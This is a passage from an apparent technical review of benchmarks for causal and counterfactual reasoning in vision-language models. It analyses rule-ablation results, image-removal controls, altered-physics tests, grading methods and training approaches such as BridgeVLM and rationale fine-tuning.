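Komanduri and colleagues repeated the counterfactual task on three models without the causal rules. The table gives each model's average score with the rules, then without them.

| Model and number of examples | Pendulum | Water Flow | Causal Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0 | 84.1 → 83.5 | 83.4 → 82.4 | 94.9 → 94.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 | 83.5 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 84.8 | 96.9 → 96.7 |
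| Qwen2.5-VL, 0 | 81.8 → 79.0 | 79.9 → 82.2 | 99.1 → 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8 | 87.4 → 87.5 | 86.7 → 86.9 | 98.4 → 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0 | 83.4 → 74.8 | 80.3 → 76.6 | 97.0 → 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8 | 86.5 → 86.9 | 88.3 → 88.0 | 97.4 → 94.6 |

Most of the differences are small, and those below a point mean little because repeated runs of the same model can differ by nearly as much. The clearest losses are Gemini's when it is given no examples, especially its 14.1-point drop in Causal Circuit. Eight solved examples make up for most of the missing rules because they also show which values change and which stay the same.

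A small difference could mean either that the model already represents the physics, so the rules add no new information, or that it does not use the rules. The second explanation is more likely for LLaVA-OneVision in the pendulum scene, because the model appears to copy the factual state, which makes no use of the rules. For Qwen2.5-VL, the first explanation is plausible for the graph's arrows, since the model recovered the pendulum's graph perfectly from single images.

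Gemini also recovered that graph perfectly when asked about its arrows, yet it loses 8.6 points in the pendulum scene when the prompt leaves out the rules. Its score of 74.8 is well below the estimated copying baseline of 84, which suggests that it changes values that should stay the same. It may be backtracking, moving the light to account for a longer shadow, because without the rules the prompt doesn't specify that the light stays where it was. If the whole loss fell on questions about the shadow, and these were half of the total, Gemini would get about 0.7 more values wrong in each reply to them. This remains a guess, because the published breakdown by intervened variable covers only runs with the rules.

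Written rules should matter more in Causal Circuit because its graph is invented, and the zero-shot results for Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL fit this. LLaVA-OneVision loses only 0.9 points without them, although it found fewer than a third of the scene's arrows when asked about them directly. The names of the values probably help it, since a question that moves the arm to "touching green light" almost states that the green light comes on.

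The scene description in the Water Flow instructions, which is separate from the numbered rules, also mentions that the ball affects the water level and the flow. Unless the researchers deleted that sentence as well, part of the graph was still in the prompt.

Qwen2.5-VL scores higher in Water Flow without the rules, by 2.3 points with no examples and 1.8 with two. This supports the earlier explanation that the model applies the rule about ball size too literally and changes the water level too often. Gemini also scored poorly on ball size, but it loses 3.7 points without the rules, so the explanation may not apply to Gemini.

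Rules can do more harm in the companion task of naming the variable that changed first. When Gemini is given two examples, its score on this task in Causal Circuit rises from 43.1 to 75.8 percent if the rules are left out. Its answers therefore depended on the rules, but the rules lowered its score.

Altering the rules would separate knowledge of physics from inattention better than removing them. Suppose a rule stated that light position does not affect shadow length. After the light moved, a model that followed the rule would keep the old length, while one that relied on physics would often change it. A model that simply copied the old length would give the same answer as one that followed the rule, so the tester would also need an altered rule that adds an effect, such as the shadow moving the lamp.

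### With step-by-step reasoning

Komanduri and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini write out their reasoning before answering, without solved examples, and none of the six counterfactual scores changed by as much as a point. Qwen2.5-VL went from 81.8 to 81.6 on the pendulum and from 79.9 to 80.6 in Water Flow, while Gemini went from 83.4 to 83.7 and from 80.3 to 80.4. Writing out the reasoning should have helped if the models knew, for example, how shadows move but failed to use that knowledge in a short reply.

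The test was probably weak because, in the procedure as printed, the model writes its reasoning before it learns which variable the question changes or what the new value will be. At that point it can describe the scene and restate the rules, but it can't work out where a particular shadow would fall.

Gemini's score in Causal Circuit fell from 97.0 to 96.1, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance in a single run. Komanduri and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning may use up the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. That seems unlikely for Gemini, which they list with a context of a million tokens.

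### What the picture adds

In Water Flow, the details that the stated categories leave out can matter a lot. Suppose the glass contains the smallest ball, the water level is low, and the question is what would happen if the ball were large. Again assuming equal categories and evenly chosen settings, the best guess from the words alone is that the level rises to medium, which is right about 65 percent of the time.

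The picture shows how low the water is. Near the top of the low range, any large ball raises it to medium, while near the bottom most large balls leave it low. A model that read the level exactly could answer correctly about 83 percent of the time. It would miss the rest because the question doesn't give the new ball's exact size.

Several controls would show whether a model uses this information. The table gives the results expected from a model that relies only on the words and from one that also uses the picture.

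| Control | Relies only on the words | Also uses the picture |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | Same answers | More errors where exact values matter |
| Picture of a different scene, same stated values | Same answers | Answers shift, or the model points out the conflict |
| Picture with a different exact level in the same category | Same answers | Answers change when the new level would end in another category |
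| Picture only, no stated values | Answers become guesses | Many answers stay correct |

The third control is the most precise, because the prompt still looks normal and its parts don't contradict each other. A model given no picture may refuse to answer, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to causation. Komanduri and colleagues report none of these controls for the counterfactual task.

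*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) provides indirect evidence that a model can do well on counterfactual questions without relying much on the video. The dataset contains 16,384 simulated clips of a single pool ball, and its multiple-choice counterfactual questions change the ball's position or speed. Before training, a small Qwen3-VL model answered about 27 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After training only on counterfactual questions, it answered 70 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy on questions about what the clip showed rose only from about 38 to 45 percent.

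Cui calls the result a "Blind Simulator" and concludes that the model largely bypasses the video. In one example, the model correctly predicts the path of a ball whose velocity is reversed but reports a collision with the wall that never happened. The model might still have extracted speeds and directions from the video without learning to answer descriptive questions about them. Running the counterfactual questions without the video would directly test whether its answers depend on it.

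### Questions without the photograph

In CCRV-Bench, Gao and colleagues gave five models all 800 of the benchmark's basic questions without the photographs. The questions cover four tasks: identifying a causal relation, predicting its effect, diagnosing the cause of a visible state and predicting the outcome of an intervention.

The score combines GPT-5.1's marks, each 0 or 1, for the right objects (e), the right mechanism (m) and the right conclusion (c):

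```
score = (e + e × m + e × m × c) / 3
```

A reply with the right objects and conclusion but the wrong mechanism therefore earns one third.

Without the photographs, the average score fell from 81.6 to 22.7 percent. Much of the fall comes from how the score combines the marks, so it overstates how much the conclusions depend on the image. A reply with the wrong objects gets no credit for anything else, and the share of replies with the right objects fell from 88.4 to 28.2 percent. The share with an acceptable conclusion, counted on its own, fell only from 84.1 to 56.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 still reached an acceptable conclusion 69.8 percent of the time.

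Without the photograph, the models' success in reaching conclusions was about two thirds of what it was with the photograph. General knowledge helps a lot in predicting, for example, what happens to a frisbee when somebody lets go of it. These figures combine all four tasks, so the share for interventions alone may be higher or lower.

### Constraints meant to remove shortcuts

The full benchmark has two basic questions per task for each of its 100 photographs. Gao and colleagues rewrote every question under four constraints, which added 3,200 more. The first column of scores below is the average over all 14 models. The other two columns compare GPT-5.1's grades with those of human annotators on a sample of 280 replies, 56 in each row.

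| Constraint | All replies, GPT-5.1 | Sample, GPT-5.1 | Sample, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 72.0 | 90.5 |
| Symbols such as Node_A replace object names | 54.4 | 50.0 | 63.1 |
| The reply must give a point on the relevant object | 41.9 | 51.2 | 76.2 |
| The model must first reject a false claim about the photograph | 90.2 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| The reply must fit a word limit, without punctuation | 54.4 | 49.4 | 63.7 |

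Gao and colleagues also calculate an "effective" score, which gives zero to any reply that breaks its constraint. This affects MiniMax-M3 most, lowering its average under the constraints from 74.0 to 34.2, because only 38.2 percent of its replies comply.

GPT-5.5's score for predicting the outcome of an intervention fell from 94.2 percent without constraints to 76.6 percent with them. Its score for identifying a causal relation was 82.3 percent in both conditions. Across the 14 models, the intervention task had the largest average drop, at 22.3 points, compared with 18.4 for prediction, 14.9 for diagnosis and 12.7 for identifying relations. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognizing causal structure than at using it to predict consequences.

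Intervention questions may have dropped the most under the constraints because they started with the highest average. Without constraints, they were the easiest of the four kinds, averaging about 82 percent. Under the constraints, all four kinds averaged between 59 and 62 percent, so the drop alone doesn't show that models find interventions especially difficult. The high starting score may have come partly from guessable outcomes, which would support the concern about shortcuts.

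The constraints also add their own demands. A four-word reply, for example, leaves little room to describe a mechanism. To see how much this matters, Gao and colleagues gave five models the correct answer along with the photograph and the constrained question. Average scores rose from 58.5 to 77.2 with symbols, from 47.0 to 58.0 with the required point and from 59.6 to 79.6 with the word limit. Models that average only 58 when given the answer aren't failing for lack of causal knowledge. InternVL3-38B hardly improved on the questions that required a point, going from 32.0 to 33.8.

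The false claim, by contrast, raised every model's score. In one question, the claim is that a man is ignoring the frisbee and refusing to touch it. To deny this, a model has to look at exactly the right part of the photograph, and the denial is already close to the answer. The grading changes too, since the criteria for 797 of the 800 questions mention handling the false claim. Gao and colleagues also gave four models general instructions to reason step by step or to question a possible false premise, and neither instruction raised the average score. The gain therefore probably comes from the altered questions and grading, and Gao and colleagues caution against reading it as greater causal ability.

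The grading adds further uncertainty. In 77.5 percent of the sampled cases, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of the three human annotators on whether a reply got the objects, mechanism and conclusion all right. The three annotators were unanimous in 83.6 percent. GPT-5.1 was stricter on average, particularly when the reply had to include a point. By its grades on all replies, that requirement lowers scores the most. By the human grades, it lowers them by 14 points, while the symbols and the word limit each lower them by about 27. The human figures are rough, with only 56 replies per row, but they confirm the direction of all four changes.

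Symbols may make models rely less on the photograph, although they were meant to make models rely on it instead of on familiar names. The five models tested without images averaged 58.5 on questions with symbols when they had the photograph and 54.8 when they didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher without the photograph (58.2) than with it (48.3). One possible reason is that a model can repeat "Node_D" from the question and earn credit for identifying the object without having seen it.

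### Errors of seeing and errors of inference

When removing the image lowers a model's score, the model may have needed the image to recognize the objects or to work out what causes what. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (2025) tests whether models can tell which of two events in an image caused the other, then modifies the questions to check whether poor results come from not recognizing what the image shows. It concludes that models recognize objects and activities well but struggle with the causal relations between them.

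Tang and colleagues look for the same split in models' written explanations. Their benchmark, CausalPhys, has 3,062 questions about images and videos. For each question, GPT-4o checks which parts of the experts' causal graph appear in the model's explanation. One score is the share of the graph's objects, attributes and events that the explanation names, and another is the share of the graph's arrows that it states.

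On average, answers from the 11 models tested included 49 to 70 percent of the items and 17 to 31 percent of the arrows, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models identify the parts of a scene but fail to connect them causally.

Some of that gap is a matter of arithmetic, because an explanation can't state an arrow without naming both of its ends. The best model, InternVL3-78B, names 70 percent of the items. If it named the two ends of an arrow independently, it would name both for

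```
0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49
```

or 49 percent of the arrows. It states 31 percent, which is more than three fifths of the arrows it was in a position to state. It might also have copied some of the names from the question without recognizing anything in the image.

A model may also use many more arrows than it states, and the arrow score counts only the stated ones. InternVL3-78B answers 59 percent of the questions correctly, nearly twice the share of arrows it states. When Tang and colleagues trained another model on answers alone, its accuracy rose while its share of stated arrows fell by more than half.

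Pratama, Han and Ding (2026), in *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, use separate scores and also vary the prompt. Their benchmark, ViLCaR, contains about 12,500 questions about photographs, mostly from two older datasets. Each question has a graph of the relevant objects, attributes, relations and background assumptions. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the question alone, with solved examples, and with causal graphs added to the prompt.

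| Score | Question only | Solved examples | Causal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the relevant features | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Connects them in sound reasoning | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

Adding the graphs improved the explanations slightly and left the answers almost unchanged. Pratama and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack structural guidance, not the capacity to reason. But if missing guidance were the main obstacle to correct answers, adding the graphs should have produced more of them. The explanations may have improved because the graphs showed the model what kind of explanation would score well. The results with graphs also come from the best-performing version of the prompt, so the small gains look larger than they would on average.

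One of Pratama and colleagues' examples casts doubt on the reasoning score. The photograph shows two women at a counter, and the question is what would happen if one ordered something from the other. Given only the question, the model described the women but said the question couldn't be answered. With the graphs, it recognized a server and a customer and answered correctly. The researchers treat the first reply as a failure to pick out what mattered, not a failure to see. That reply scored 0 for finding the relevant features but 0.64 for reasoning, almost exactly the model's average over the whole test.

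## Changed rules and transfer to new systems

A model can often answer an ordinary pendulum question from general knowledge of shadows, without using the picture or the written rules. If the tester changes how shadows behave and states the new rule, a model that relies on general knowledge will answer incorrectly.

### A reversed shadow

Suppose the prompt adds a rule: every light casts the shadow it would normally cast from the mirror-image position, on the other side of overhead. A light at 60 then acts like an ordinary light at 140. In the equations, 200 − light replaces light, and everything else stays the same. If the pendulum hangs at 0 and the light moves from 100 to 60, the shadow is still 6.9 long, but its centre is at

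```
10 + 6.25 × 0.727 ≈ 14.5
```

instead of 5.5. The table compares the two rules for this question and two others.

| Change | Shadow before | After, ordinary rule | After, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from 100 to 60, pendulum at 0 | 3 long, centred at 10 | 6.9 long, centred at 5.5 | 6.9 long, centred at 14.5 |
| Light from 100 to 60, pendulum at −40 | 5.6 long, centred at 7.2 | 3 long, centred at 2.0 | 11.2 long, centred at 12.4 |
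| Pendulum from 0 to 40, light at 100 | 3 long, centred at 10 | 5.6 long, centred at 12.8 | 5.6 long, centred at 12.8 |

With the pendulum at 0, a model that puts the shadow's centre at 5.5 is probably relying on remembered physics, and one that leaves it at 10 is probably copying the original value. A model could reach the correct answer, 14.5, by working out the familiar answer and swapping left for right. This method fails with the pendulum at −40, because the ordinary shadow shrinks while the reversed one doubles in length. When only the pendulum moves, both rules give the same answer, because swapping left and right doesn't move an overhead light. A model that reverses every answer after reading a strange rule would get this question wrong.

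Altering a familiar rule is a harder test than inventing a new one, because a model may apply the original rule out of habit. This difficulty arises in the reversed pendulum scene but not in Causal Circuit, where the rules are invented. Even so, a model that answers 14.5 has only applied a rule it has just read, and it might be unable to work out the same rule from pictures of shadows.

Tests of this kind predate the current benchmarks. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as addition in base nine, where 35 + 26 is 62, not 61. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CLadder*, generated questions from formal causal graphs and set some of them in stories that contradict common sense. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) applies the idea to physics, with three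 invented worlds of increasing difficulty. It describes them in everyday language because modern physics terms might prompt a model to recall a textbook.

### Invented scenes in Causal3D

Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a few images from each Causal3D scene and asked them to recover the causal graph. The prompt named the variables, and the models filled in a grid showing which variables cause which. The models did much better on the physical scenes than on the invented ones, where Liu and colleagues call their performance poor.

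The comparison is a little unfair because pictures of the simplest invented scene cannot reveal the causal direction. The cube's volume is always 1.5 times the ball's, which fits "the ball determines the cube" exactly as well as "the cube determines the ball". The equation for the mirror scene is equally ambiguous, since it sets the outgoing light equal to the incoming light, but there general knowledge supplies the direction. Some larger scenes do contain clues, such as two causes that vary independently, though these are hard to spot in a few images. The gap is therefore good evidence that the models used familiar physics to find the causal direction, but weak evidence that they reason badly without it.

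The intervention questions use only physical scenes. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the right outcome at least 96 percent of the time for the mirror and the lens. For the magnet, GPT-4o scored 50 percent, Gemini 0 percent and Claude 13 percent. Random choices would usually get some questions right, so Gemini's zero suggests a consistent mistake. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on prior knowledge and largely ignored the evidence in the images. But the magnet obeys real physics, so that prior knowledge can fail even when the rules haven't changed.

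### Drawing a world with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 text-to-image models. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer appears, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The paper's benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on middle-school science, geography and sociology, each in three versions. The first follows the ordinary rule, the second changes the rule and describes what the picture should show, and the third changes the rule but leaves the model to infer the outcome. For example, if gravity pulled to the left, the model might have to infer where a dropped apple would land.

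The table gives the scores of five programs on a scale from 0 to 1, with Gemini-3-Pro as the grader.

| Program | Ordinary rule | Altered rule, outcome described | Altered rule, outcome left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 programs do worse under altered rules, but for most of them, the larger part of the loss occurs even when the prompt describes the strange outcome and they don't have to infer it. Nano Banana Pro loses 0.17 with the description and another 0.09 without it. GPT-Image-1.5 is an exception, losing 0.16 and then another 0.18. Most programs seem to have more trouble drawing an unusual picture than working out what it should contain. The scoring also adds to the drop, because a program that scores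 below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario gets zero for both altered-rule versions.

Lei and colleagues also tested the ten open models on 198 prompts that use simple symbols, to reduce the demands of drawing. The average score was 0.38 under ordinary rules and 0.33 under altered ones. The models therefore mostly fail to apply even familiar rules, and changing the rules makes them only slightly worse. Without the scores for ordinary rules, the 0.33 would have looked like strong evidence that the models cannot set aside familiar physics.

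### Stronger language models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six language models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The other four scored between 52 and 56.

The questions have no single correct answer, so these scores are not accuracy rates. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into causal links, and half of the score is the share of links that the answer states clearly, so a false link can count if it is clearly worded. The other half comes from a checklist written for each question, which covers points such as staying within the premise and including the main mechanisms. On a sample of answers, the combined score correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, so it tracks what people consider a good explanation. But the benchmark has no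 matching questions about the real world, so it can't be used to measure how much the hypothetical premise lowers the scores.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that the best models now solve well-defined, textbook-style problems in real physics almost perfectly. Its expert reviewers found that many apparent failures came from faulty questions or grading. On one benchmark, correcting these faults raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

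Models have more trouble in worlds with altered laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) placed eleven frontier models in 22 simulated worlds, some with a different law of gravity and some with invisible matter. The models had to discover each world's law by proposing experiments and studying how objects moved, then explain it in words and write a program for it. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed when they had to uncover hidden structure.

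Discovering a law is harder than applying one, so this result doesn't show that the models would fail if someone told them the law. A tester could check whether they would by giving them the correct law for each world and asking them to predict the next trajectory. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Habit and reluctance

A model that does worse under strange rules may still be able to reason with them. It might treat the premise as a mistake and answer about the real world, or a familiar answer might interfere with its reasoning. People experience such interference too, and psychologists do not conclude from it that people cannot reason. For example, people are slower to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and they more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

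Wrong answers can help separate these possibilities. Reluctance and interference should both push a model toward the ordinary answer, which is 5.5 for the reversed shadow. A model that can't apply the new rule should make more varied errors. To tell reluctance from interference, a tester could present the scene as a computer game with its own physics. That should make the premise easier to accept, but the habit would remain.

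Some evidence suggests that habit matters, though its effect looks modest. In the CF-World prompts that describe the strange outcome, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of key objects and attributes with descriptions to weaken their usual associations. All ten open models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the answers scoring below 60 drifted from the premise. The share was 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5, 30.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 35 and 39 percent for the other models. For every model, these weak answers had missing or unsupported causal links between events more often than they drifted from the premise. GPT-5.5 had such links in 49.3 percent of its weak answers.

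*Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces the problem to training. It represents a question as a pair (T, Z), where T is 0 for the factual version and 1 for the counterfactual one, and Z is the rest of the question. It argues that training data teach a model P(Y | T = 0, Z), the distribution of answers Y to factual questions, and nothing directly about T = 1. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because training text contains many physics exercises, plans and accounts of what might have been. The argument is more convincing for altered laws of nature, since few texts explain how shadows would change if light behaved differently.

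### Building the graph into the model

If models struggle to use a causal graph written in the prompt, researchers could try building the graph into the model, as Yu and colleagues do with BridgeVLM. BridgeVLM takes several images, works out a causal graph for the variables in them, and converts the graph into "Causal Tokens", which enter the language model alongside the word tokens. Extra layers in the language model then pass information along the graph's arrows. The causal layer in the CausalVAE network has a similar role, but BridgeVLM answers questions instead of redrawing the picture.

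On CausalVLBench's intervention task, in which the model names the variable that changed first, BridgeVLM scores 54.4 percent. A comparison model with the causal information in its prompt scores 33.2 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four variables. On Causal3D, the gain is smaller, from 43.6 to 49.0 percent.

The largest gain is in recovering the graph, where the F1 score rises from 33.4 to 75.1 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of proposed arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of true arrows found:

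```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The pendulum graph has four arrows among twelve ordered pairs of variables. A program that answered yes to every pair would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 50 percent. So the comparison model starts below a trivial rule, at least for a graph like this one. BridgeVLM's 75 percent is well above it, and matches the score for proposing four arrows and getting three right. But Komanduri and colleagues use only three scenes, whose graphs have twelve arrows in total. If BridgeVLM trained on images from those same scenes, it could have memorized the arrows.

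BridgeVLM's counterfactual score on CausalVLBench, listed as 87.7, is much less impressive when compared with simply copying the original values. If the score covers only the pendulum scene and uses the benchmark's usual scoring, it implies that BridgeVLM got about 51 percent of the shadow values right after the light or the pendulum moved. Copying would get about 36 percent. Qwen2.5-VL does about as well as BridgeVLM with eight solved examples and no extra training. If 87.7 is instead an average over all three scenes, LLaVA-OneVision scores almost the same without examples, at 87.5, although it appears to copy in two of the three. In either case, BridgeVLM's large improvement in finding the causal graph comes with little or no advantage in predicting values. This is consistent with the fact that the graph doesn't specify how far a shadow moves.

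It is less clear whether BridgeVLM's skill carries over to other tests. The listing for Yu and colleagues' paper says BridgeVLM scored 94.3 on one measure from CELLO, a separate benchmark of causal questions about images, but gives no score for the untuned base model. Without that score, we can't tell how much the training helped. The two tests may also require partly different skills, because CELLO's graphs connect objects, such as one supporting another, while CausalVLBench's connect variables such as angle and length.

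### Training on explanations and difficult examples

Another approach is to train models on causal explanations. Tang and colleagues use the experts' graphs in CausalPhys to train models to give explanations that follow the right causes, a method they call causal rationale-informed fine-tuning. They report substantial gains in both accuracy and explanations for several models, whereas training on answers alone had made a model state fewer of the graph's arrows. But the training and grading graphs have the same form, so a model could improve partly by learning what kind of explanation scores well.

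*Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* also uses causal graphs to guide training, but for questions about video. Its full method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 60.1 to 72.6 percent. Without the reward for correct graphs, accuracy was 66.3 percent. The graph reward seems to help, at least on the benchmark introduced with the method.

Training on explanations can also teach a model to follow familiar wording. *CausalFlip* (2026) tests this with questions designed so that matching them to similarly worded ones leads to wrong answers. Models trained to write out their reasoning were still misled by associations between words, while models trained to carry out the steps internally did substantially better. A further test adds irrelevant text before the reasoning steps without changing the causal relations, so a model that follows those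 relations should give the same answer.

*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on "hard negatives", wrong answers that closely resemble the right one, improved their judgments about which event caused which, and that the gains held up outside the training domain. Better judgments of this kind would help a model choose the direction of the arrows in a causal graph, but they wouldn't be enough to predict how much a larger ball raises the water.

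### Learning a method for new systems

Some researchers train small models from scratch, which gives them control over all the training data. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on short causal chains illustrating the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The model could then answer questions about longer chains than any in its training data, so it had learned something more general than the individual chains. But the rule covers only whether one variable affects another, and predicting a counterfactual about a pendulum also requires knowing the size of the effect.

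In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) come closer to what the pendulum question requires. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on text generated from many structural causal models. In these systems, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. For some of the systems, the training text included the results of interventions but no counterfactual questions or answers, and the network could still answer counterfactual questions about those systems.

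Suppose the data for one of these systems show that B = 2A + noise. In one case, A is 1 and B is 2.5, so the noise is 0.5. If A had been 3 with the same noise, B would have been 6.5. The network must estimate the weight of 2 from this system's data, because other systems have different weights. But it can learn from those systems how to recover the noise and reuse it. A table of stored counterfactual answers would not work here, because the training data contained no counterfactual answers for the new system.

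All of these systems use the same type of equation, with noise added to the result. This rules out cases like the strange version of Water Flow, in which the water in the glass has the opposite effect when the ball is large. Butkus and Kriegeskorte therefore show that a network trained only to predict text can learn a general method for counterfactuals within one family of systems. They don't show that the network could handle a new kind of equation, or that large vision-language models learn such a method from ordinary text and images.

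### Transfer that would count

For CausalVLBench, a convincing test of transfer would change one mechanism and check whether a trained model revises only that one. Suppose a model has trained on the ordinary glass and now sees a narrower one, in which a ball raises the water twice as much:

```
ordinary glass:  level = radius³ + h
narrower glass:  level = 2 × radius³ + h
```

The narrower glass contains a ball of radius 0.5, and the water level is 2.25. The new equation gives h = 2, so a ball of radius 1 would raise the level to 4. A model still using the old equation would get h = 2.125 and predict a level of about 3.1. A model that copied the observed level would answer 2.25. If the question sets the water level directly, the jet should behave as it did in the ordinary glass, because the mechanism for the flow hasn't changed.

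The table lists some other changes that would test different parts of the skill, along with ways a model could succeed without having learned to use a new mechanism.

| Test after training on the ordinary glass | Other ways to succeed |
|---|---|
| New pictures of the same glass | Stored answers for each combination of categories |
| The same glass with unfamiliar names for the variables | Matching the new names to the old answers |
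| A glass in which larger balls lower the water | Reversing the familiar answer |
| A narrower glass | Always predicting a larger change |
| A different system with a different graph | General knowledge, if the system is familiar |

The tester should describe the new mechanism in words or show it through examples of interventions, but keep counterfactual answers about the new system out of the training data. The results should include accuracy on the descendants that actually change, along with the scores of the base model before training and of a copy trained on the same questions with answers alone. If the specially trained model beats both on questions about the narrower glass, leaves the flow mechanism unchanged, and rarely gives the old glass's answer, it has probably learned to treat mechanisms as separate parts.

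## Evidence from stated reasoning and from inside the model

Two models can give the same answer to every pendulum question even if one calculates where the light's rays land and the other uses a lookup table. Researchers therefore also examine the reasoning a model writes down and the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Written causal chains

*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) tested whether models that explain causes fluently can also lay them out as a chain. The benchmark has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, split equally among association, intervention and counterfactuals. One question asks what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach.

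In the Text-Only Probe, the model answers in ordinary sentences. In the Chain-Text Probe, it must first write a chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Intervention questions require at least one arrow and counterfactual questions at least two. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the text and the chains from 0 to 10, and the Abstraction Gap compares the two scores:

```
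gap = (text score − chain score) / text score
```

The text score comes from the Text-Only Probe. On counterfactual questions, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for text and 1.37 for chains, a gap of 0.83. The table gives the counterfactual scores for all eight models and the chain scores of the five that Hoang and Hasan trained further. The last column is the gap before training, averaged over intervention and counterfactual questions.

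| Model | Text | Chain | Chain after training | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 7.28 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.99 | 4.28 | 6.47 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2 | 7.12 | 2.51 | – | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 4.68 | 1.60 | 3.70 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | – | 0.84 |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | – | 0.88 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.06 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

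Seven models had gaps above 0.50, with Qwen-VL-Chat just over the line at 0.501. Most of the seven scored 6 to 8 for text and below 2.5 for chains. Hoang and Hasan describe the whole group this way, but Qwen-VL-Chat's chains scored higher and LLaVA-CoT's text scored lower.

The training set had 45,000 examples, about 30,000 of which included a chain, since association questions don't need one. Training helped Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-CoT, had almost no effect on mPLUG-Owl2 and made MiniGPT-4 worse. When Hoang and Hasan left the chains out of the training examples, MiniGPT-4's score was nearly the same, at 0.53. They conclude that training can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create one it lacks.

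The low scores may simply reflect the models' frequent failure to write a causal chain. CogVLM2 wrote text without any chain in 81.3 percent of its replies, and LLaVA-RLHF returned a blank in 76.4 percent. These replies don't show which causal links the models would have included in a chain. MiniGPT-4's failure after training is also hard to attribute to a lack of causal knowledge alone, because a model without such knowledge could still learn to put arrows between phrases.

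When Hoang and Hasan replaced the arrows with commas, MiniGPT-4's gap grew from 0.70 to 0.99, so the arrow symbol wasn't the obstacle. Asking for the text before the chain shrank the gap for all four models tested, and Qwen-VL-Chat's fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a lack of structure from trouble with the format.

A good causal chain is also limited evidence, because a model that writes its text first can produce the chain by turning its own sentences into arrows. A single chain can't describe the pendulum scene, where two causes both affect the shadow. The gap was 0.31 for the more recent Qwen3-VL and about zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is not a fixed feature of vision-language models.

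### Which event caused which

*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* uses two tests, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, that avoid the format problem by having models compare finished captions. Each photograph comes with two captions that differ only in causal order, such as one in which rain causes a woman to hold an umbrella and one in which the umbrella causes the rain. VQA-Causal has 1,947 photographs and VCR-Causal has 3,511, and both express each pair of captions with 12 different causal phrases.

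On VQA-Causal, only LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 scored above 52 percent, with 53 and 58 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people score 98 to 99 percent. Nine of the models were also tested on the objects and activities in the same photographs, and they scored between 72 and 96 percent.

A model can average near 50 percent and still have a consistent bias. NegCLIP averaged 51 percent on VQA-Causal, but it scored 60 to 70 percent with phrases that put the effect first, such as "is caused by", and 26 to 39 percent with phrases that put the cause first, such as "lead to". A model that simply preferred captions beginning with the woman would show the same pattern. Qwen3-VL scored 42 percent, which also suggests a systematic preference for the wrong caption rather than guessing.

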